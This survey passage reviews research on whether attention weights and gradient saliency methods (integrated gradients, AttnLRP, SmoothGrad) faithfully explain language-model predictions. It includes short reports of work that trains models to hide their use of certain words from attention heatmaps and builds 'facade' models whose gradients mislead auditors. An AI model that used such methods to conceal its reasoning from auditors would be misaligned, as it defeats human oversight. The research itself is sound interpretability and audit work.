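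They then proposed four tests. In the first, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. If it performs just as well, it doesn't need attention for the task, and its weights are a poor test case for either side. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and on another news task from 0.964 to 0.960. It fell more on IMDB, from 0.902 to 0.879, and on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

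Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the two news tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two, 20 Newsgroups, also produced the lowest correlations in the consistency table above, so the figure of 0.37 for IMDB is a fairer measure of how well attention agrees with gradients in a BiLSTM.

The second test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, a set of short film reviews, the models produced similar weights. On Diabetes, their weights for records without the diagnosis varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for the same records less impressive. But a heatmap of such a record would still depend partly on the random seed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it.

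For the third test they trained a complete adversarial model, $a$, to make the same predictions as an ordinary model, $b$, using different weights. On each text it minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the two predictions differ, and the second measures how much the two sets of attention weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the model more for using different weights. This addresses the objection that attention weights aren't a primitive, because one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text.

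On IMDB, an adversarial model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, no worse than the ordinary model's. On Diabetes, F1 did not fall at a divergence of 0.409, but it dropped to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, but concede their claim that adversarial weights exist for some tasks.

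The last test uses the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word on its own, without any context. Wiegreffe and Pinter forced this network to average the words with a given set of weights, both in training and in testing. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help it. The F1 scores were:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
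| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights did badly on every task except Anemia, a second diagnosis task using hospital records. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to a skewed dataset in which a few words are enough to predict the answer. They take the results as evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words are useful.

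The Diabetes result is the most striking, but the IMDB result is cleaner evidence. The adversarial model that supplied the Diabetes weights had an F1 of only 0.690, while the one for IMDB predicted as well as the ordinary model. The IMDB adversarial weights were still worse for the simple network than equal weights, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that the two heatmaps aren't equally good. The result also supports the original worry, because the adversarial model is a real, accurate classifier whose heatmap highlights unhelpful words. This is presumably because the BiLSTM moves the information needed for the prediction to wherever the weight is. The model's accuracy would give a user no reason to distrust the heatmap.

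The test also cannot establish that the ordinary weights are faithful, because it shows only that they are useful to a different network, not how the BiLSTM used the words.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank hidden states by importance, leaving aside whether each hidden state still represents its word. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. The final attention layer was over words in some models and over sentences in others.

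Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But removing it didn't change the decision in the vast majority of texts, even in models that attend to sentences, where there are usually ten or fewer weights. Part of the reason may be that texts repeat information. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any one of them may be enough to classify the question.

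Serrano and Smith therefore removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed, which should take few removals if the weights are ranked well. They compared the order given by the attention weights with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose hidden states drew on neighbouring words or on the whole text, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In recurrent models that attend to words, the decision often stayed the same even after a very large share of the weights had been removed. An explanation listing every word whose weight must be removed to change the decision could therefore run to hundreds of words, too many to be much use even if the list were correct.

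The results were better in models that pass each word's embedding directly to the attention layer. It took far fewer removals to change the decision, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's results for their averaging model.

The gradient order was worse than the attention order at finding a single decisive item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing its top item changed the decision less often than removing the item with the highest attention weight. Its advantage came from cases that needed several removals. Part of that advantage may exist because gradients have a sign. The gradient order starts with the items that support the decision, while the attention order can also remove items that oppose it, which makes the model more confident.

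### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

These experiments rely heavily on classifying single texts. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that such tasks are a poor test because attention hardly matters in them. They altered the attention weights of recurrent models on a wider range of tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

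| | Original score | Change with equal weights in training and testing | Change with weights shuffled in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| SNLI (two sentences) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| CNN (question and news story) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| English to German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The weights on the words of the first sentence depend on the second. In a task with a single text, the model can compare the words only with a fixed vector that it learned in training. Vashishth and colleagues say that attention in single-text tasks works as a gate, which makes each position count more or less, and that its weights can't be read as the reasoning behind the prediction. They think the weights do reflect the reasoning in tasks with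 two texts.

The first half of this argument helps explain why Jain and Wallace could change the weights so freely, but the second half is weaker. With equal weights, accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal removes that effect. The drop therefore shows that the model needs the information in the weights, but not that the words with the highest weights are the important ones.

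Vashishth and colleagues have more direct evidence. They found that removing the position with the highest weight, rather than a random one, made a much bigger difference to the output in tasks with two texts than in tasks with one. But Jain and Wallace found that attention weights had a correlation of only 0.20 with gradients on CNN, where shuffling the weights does the most damage. News stories are long and most of their words are irrelevant to the question, which may explain some of the difference.

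### Words that count against the prediction

In an example from Vashishth and colleagues' single-text models, a review called a film "great" but added that it was "too bad" it wasn't available on home video. The model gave its highest weights to "great", "too" and "bad". Attention weights can't be negative, so a heatmap colours all three words the same, even though "great" and "too bad" express opposite sentiments.

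Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often these scores mislead. They removed the word or image region with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. If confidence rose, that word or region had been working against the prediction, and they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the input, because a model may react to the unnatural input that removal creates as well as to the missing word or region.

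| Share of violations | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of its gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention mainly to its lack of a sign, but their results suggest a second cause. On AG News, multiplying by the size of the gradient reduced violations more than the sign did, although the size adds no information about direction. If attention picks out a word with almost no effect, removing it may raise or lower the confidence more or less at random, so some violations probably come from irrelevant words rather than words that count against the prediction.

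The usual measures of faithfulness didn't reveal the problem. On some models, raw attention scored well on them despite violations in about 40% of cases. Those measures remove many words at once, which can hide an error about the top word.

### Results for transformers

Jain and Wallace drew their conclusions for recurrent models, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only recurrent models. Serrano and Smith say that attention with several heads could behave differently. The figures from these experiments can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

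The finding that attention weights hardly matter in single-text tasks doesn't carry over to BERT. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in its successive layers, accuracy fell substantially on these tasks too. The drop is unsurprising because a transformer moves information between positions only through attention. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether a particular heatmap identifies the right words.

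The problem with word labels carries over, and it gets worse as more layers mix information between positions. The exclusivity problem also carries over, given Brunner and colleagues' proof about BERT's heads. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models, including BERT, to hide their use of certain words, and most of the models lost little accuracy. The objection that attention is not a primitive doesn't apply to these models, because they compute their own weights.

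Raw attention also failed Liu and colleagues' test in two transformers that answer questions about images. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped less than in simpler models, where the violation rate was 14 percentage points lower. In separate experiments, adding layers to recurrent and convolutional models made violations more common for almost every method. All of these networks are small by current standards, and none generates text from left to right as today's language models do.

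### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that attention in a BiLSTM correlates only weakly with gradients and that other weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's guided network gives good evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words are useful, and Jain and Wallace's results don't contradict this.

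Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for the output, so two incompatible heatmaps with the same prediction are a serious problem for them. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides *an* explanation and not *the* explanation. If a plausible account is enough, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and researchers would have to ask people whether the account is plausible. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that someone who wants to understand how the model links inputs to outputs can sensibly require that there be only one explanation, and they say that their own results should make such a person cautious.

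Exclusivity is too strict a test if a text contains two pieces of evidence that would each have been enough for the prediction, because then two different heatmaps can both be right. A heatmap could also pass the test and still rank the words badly, for example in the SNLI model, where any change to the weights can disrupt the prediction.

Researchers also disagree about what an experimenter may change. Replacing the attention weights for one text tests whether that model's output depends on them, while training an adversarial model tests whether another model could behave the same way with different attention weights. Grimsley and colleagues, whose argument Bastings and Filippova summarise, argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all, because nobody can change the attention in a deep network while keeping every other variable fixed.

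Bastings and Filippova argue against using attention to find the important words, partly on the basis of these experiments. Researchers often judge attention by how well it matches gradients, so they could just use the gradients, which take one line of code to compute. Even in translation, where researchers first used attention maps to see which words correspond, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched the words better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, so a developer who replaces attention still has to check the replacement.

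## How gradient-based saliency is computed and where it fails

Nearly all the saliency methods a developer could use instead of attention start from the gradient of an output. They then use this gradient differently, which affects which tokens appear dark on the heatmap.

### From a gradient to one score per token

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the logit of a word, and let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The plain gradient for that token is the vector

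$$g_t=\nabla_{e_t}f(x)$$

Its length, one common score for a token, measures how much the output reacts when the embedding moves a tiny step in the most influential direction. Another score is gradient times input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_t=e_t\cdot g_t$$

The idea comes from linear models, where a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. In a neural network, $s_t$ estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant.

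These two scores can rank tokens differently, as an example with embeddings of only two numbers shows.

| | Token A | Token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Length of the gradient | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Gradient times input | −0.5 | 1.2 |

Token A scores more than twice as high as token B by gradient length, but gradient times input ranks token B higher and gives token A a negative score. Neither score shows how the output would change if a word were replaced. A small step from the embedding of "hate" produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token, so the gradient describes the model's response to inputs it never receives.

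The gradients of deep networks can also vary a lot between nearly identical inputs, which makes heatmaps noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $N$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}E(x+\eta_k),\qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ is any of the other methods, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With text, the noise has to be added to the embeddings.

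### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even though the input made all the difference to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, hardly helps here. With $\sigma=0.5$, only about 2.3% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02.

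Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

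In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

That is exactly the difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$. Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. If each token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding entries, the token scores have the same total. In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of $f(x)-f(x')$, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large.

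They derived integrated gradients from axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that the method is unique under different sets of axioms.

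Attribution methods that satisfy reasonable axioms can still disagree. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order, give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

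### How the baseline changes the answer for text

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for a photograph, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero is the extreme case. They acknowledge that this input doesn't correspond to any text. Other options are a different sentence or a sequence of padding tokens, the placeholders that bring short texts up to a fixed length.

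Suppose a simple classifier computes its "negative" logit by adding one number per word: 0.2 for "I", 2.0 for "hate", 0.1 for "the" and 0.6 for "movie". "Love" would add −1.8, a padding token would add 0.4, and an all-zero embedding would add 0. In this model, the integrated gradient of a word is its own number minus the number for its replacement in the baseline.

| Baseline | I | hate | the | movie | Total |
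| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-zero embeddings | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Padding tokens | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| "I love the movie" | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but "the" slightly supports the label in the first row, counts against it in the second and has no effect in the third. Each row's total is the difference between the actual output and the output for that row's baseline, so the rows explain different things. A heatmap without a stated baseline is therefore hard to interpret. In a nonlinear model, the baseline also determines which gradients go into the average. In the saturation example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0.

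An all-zero input isn't a neutral baseline, even for images. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients were the same for both. Gradient times input differed, and so did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, because zero represents black in one network and white in the other. Integrated gradients matched when a black image was the baseline for both networks.

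### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output one layer at a time. It starts with the logit, calls it the relevance of the last layer, and passes it back through the network until it reaches the input. A neuron that adds up several inputs shares out its relevance in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

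Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ji}$ is its weight in neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the neuron's total. If a neuron receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, its total is 2, and a relevance of 4 splits into 6 and −2. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become huge. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 would split a relevance of 2 into 60 and −58. The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, limits the size of the shares and prevents division by zero.

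The aim is conservation, meaning that total relevance is the same in every layer. Each score then has the same units as the logit, as with integrated gradients.

Transformers contain operations for which the standard rules work badly. Early versions of LRP for transformers used its rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance back through the feed-forward networks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for each of the difficult operations:

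- **Weights times values.** AttnLRP first divides a head's relevance among the products of weight and value in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value.
- **Softmax.** The relevance of the attention weights passes back to the scores $x_i$ from which softmax computed them, by the rule $R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\big(R_i-\alpha_i\sum_jR_j\big)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight. Some relevance gets lost here. Softmax gives equal weights even when all the scores are 0, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.
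- **Normalisation.** Transformers regularly rescale their representations by dividing them by a measure of their size. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. A straightforward linear approximation would lose about 99% of it.

An earlier method by Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, so it assigned all of a head's relevance to the values. A word therefore received no relevance for directing the head's attention to other words. AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the queries and keys, and through them to the words that determined where the head attended.

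*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the saliency calculation as the input times a modified gradient, which needs only one backward pass however many tokens there are. In erasure tests on Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP did better than every other method Achtibat and colleagues tried.

It also produces a relevance score for every neuron between input and output. When Microsoft's small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", a neuron in layer 17 that responds most strongly to texts about cold weather had a notably high score. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, and the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that the sweets neuron can push the output towards sweets. It is weaker evidence about the cold-weather neuron, because they changed both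 at once.

LRP breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two small networks that compute the same function but get different LRP scores. This is a serious objection if the scores are supposed to describe how the output depends on the input, because that dependence is the same in both networks. It's less serious if the goal is to explain how a particular network computed its output. Even then, the scores also depend on the choice of propagation rules. Splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors is a sensible convention that Achtibat and colleagues justify mathematically, but it doesn't follow from the network's computation alone.

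### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect heatmaps that are plausible but not faithful. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, though it could only guess on new images. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change substantially in both cases.

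Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an image network. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's, failed for the same reason.

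Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that this partly reconstructs the input image. The result looks like a drawing of the object, so people readily take it for a good explanation. But an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

Randomising a network's top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to around zero. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its distance from the baseline. A black pixel therefore gets a score of 0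 in any network, so the shape of a white digit on a black background survives whatever the gradient is.

Token embeddings should produce an effect similar to that of black backgrounds in images. If the gradient $g_t$ is random, the typical size of $e_t\cdot g_t$ is proportional to the length of the embedding $e_t$, so tokens with long embeddings would tend to look important even in an untrained model.

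Later work questioned how much the tests show about a method in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both passed. They highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Maps from trained and random networks may look alike on an ordinary photograph of a single object because there is little else to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights in an image classifier.

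Failing these tests is a good reason not to use a method for debugging, at least on similar data, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it works. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would pass both tests, because different weights would give different noise.

### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this is still true if the added number depends on the input. Let $g(x)$ be any function and add it to the logit $f_i(x)$ of every class $i$:

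$$\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

The new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input, but $g$ can make its logit gradients anything. For example, if $g$ is 100 times one number in the embedding of "the", then "the" becomes the darkest word in the heatmap. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. Heatmaps of the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner of every picture, while heatmaps of its probabilities matched the original model's.

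This problem is easy to avoid by explaining a probability or the difference between two logits. $g(x)$ cancels out in the difference, so Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores avoid the problem too, although they were designed for another purpose.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradients of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, are also unreliable. Adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1{,}000{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 1,000. Integrated gradients would average out such a ripple with an exact integral, but a sum over a few hundred steps might not.

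Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, exploited the same weakness in language models. They trained a "facade" model with misleading gradients, for instance concentrated on words like "the" and "of", and merged its layers with those of an ordinary model. The merged model made the same predictions as the ordinary one, but its saliency maps marked unimportant words as highly important. This is possible because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a component that contributes almost nothing to a prediction can still dominate the gradient if its output changes sharply enough with the input. They showed this for text classification, for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for question answering.

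An auditor therefore can't rely on gradients if the model's developer has a reason to mislead, as Pruthi and colleagues found for attention. But the experiment used a model deliberately built to have misleading gradients, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary models usually look sensible when training does nothing to ensure it. They hypothesize that a classifier implicitly learns what typical examples of each class look like. If so, a logit gradient would show how to make an image more typical of its class, which may differ from what the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

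Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training some networks to match the distribution of the images better and one to match it worse. The gradients of the better-matched networks were better at identifying pixels those networks could do without. Surprisingly, they were also better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels the standard network could do without. This suggests that much of what makes a gradient map look informative comes from the images rather than the particular model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretability, but they experimented only on image classifiers, and the effect may not be equally strong for text.

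### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients have a better theoretical justification than plain gradients, but for some common purposes they can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

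A method is *complete* if its feature scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline, which can be one input or many. It is *linear* if, when the model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The task is to infer how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark affects a model that reads X-rays. In each case, the user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "increasing" and "decreasing", from the attribution alone.

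Now consider models with one feature, which has the value 1, and a baseline of 0. The table gives the models' outputs.

| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires a score of 1 for all three models, because the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of model A, lowers that of model B and leaves that of model C unchanged. A user who sees only a score of 1 cannot tell which model it came from. If the user says "increasing" with probability $p$ whenever the score is 1, the answer is right for model A with probability $p$ and for model B with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user guessed without seeing the score.

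The same construction works with many features. Linearity isolates the feature in question, and completeness fixes its score using only the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline. Whatever the model does near the input, one can bend the function further away until the score comes out as desired. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any local behaviour and any score, provided that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is rich enough to include the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size are. The theorem states the result in terms of specificity and sensitivity, the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses in the worst case:

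$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Model C behaves like the saturation example, where integrated gradients gave a score of 1 and the gradient was 0. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this a flaw in the gradient method. But for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change, 0 is the right answer and 1 is misleading. The two methods measure different things, so which one is right depends on what the user wants to find out.

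### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably distinguish a feature that matters locally from one that doesn't, if the change is small enough. Linear models are also an exception, since every method the paper considers recovers how a linear model behaves. The theorem doesn't cover AttnLRP either, because softmax and the networks' constant terms absorb some of the relevance and so the method isn't strictly complete, but this doesn't show that AttnLRP is reliable.

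The theorem also concerns changes near the input, not the replacement of a feature with its baseline value. A complete and linear score equals the effect of that replacement when features contribute separately, as in the table for "I hate the movie", but generally not when words interact.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the worst-case result matters in practice. They show that for a very simple family of functions, $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then checked the attributions against how the networks behaved when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes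 much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The image test is harsh because it tests single pixels, which rarely matter by themselves. None of the experiments used text. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. So the results are a good reason to distrust a positive integrated gradient as a sign that increasing a feature would raise the output, but they don't measure how often a token heatmap is wrong.

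### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. To test whether a model reacts to a feature, they sample values of that feature at random and check whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one. If it does have an effect, the chance of finding it after $n$ runs is at least

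$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the range of values sampled and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect an effect of this size more than 90% of the time. The guarantee also requires a known limit on the slope, which is hard to obtain for a large language model.

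Many questions about text are easier to answer because they concern a specific change. To find out whether the buying agent would still have refused without the word "final", a developer can delete the word or replace it with another, then run the model again. Choosing between deletion and replacement is much like choosing a baseline, but the choice is now an explicit part of the question.

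## How accurate heatmaps are on current language models

The impossibility theorem leaves open how often heatmaps are wrong on ordinary text. Researchers mostly rely on erasure tests, because nobody knows the true explanation to compare a heatmap with. If a heatmap is accurate, removing the words it shades dark should change the model's output, and keeping only those words should preserve it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

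DeYoung and colleagues turned these two checks into standard measures in a 2020 benchmark called ERASER. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its own prediction on the full text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the top $k$ percent of words according to the heatmap. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r_k)$$

where $x\setminus r_k$ is the text without those words. A faithful heatmap should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Researchers usually average over several values of $k$.

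Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "I hate the movie", 0.55 for "I the movie" and 0.85 for "hate" alone. If the heatmap ranks "hate" first, its comprehensiveness is 0.35 and its sufficiency is 0.05, and both scores look good. But a model trained on ordinary text may be less confident about "I the movie" simply because it is ungrammatical. If deleting "movie" instead lowered the probability to 0.60, most of the 0.35 drop would have little to do with "hate".

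### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan tried to reduce this problem in 2024 with soft perturbation. Instead of deleting the top words, they keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise set it to zero. They then measure how far the model's output probabilities move, using the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The soft version of sufficiency is

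$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;H_0-H_s)}{H_0}$$

where $H_s$ is the distance after the perturbation and $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better this time.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this measure. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original whether or not the method ranked the words well. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and reached 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

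Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 keep an average of 0.88 words out of four. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which have the same ranking but keep an average of 1.6 words. Another method set to $\pi=0.4$ would keep just as many. Huang and Chan compute the result for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

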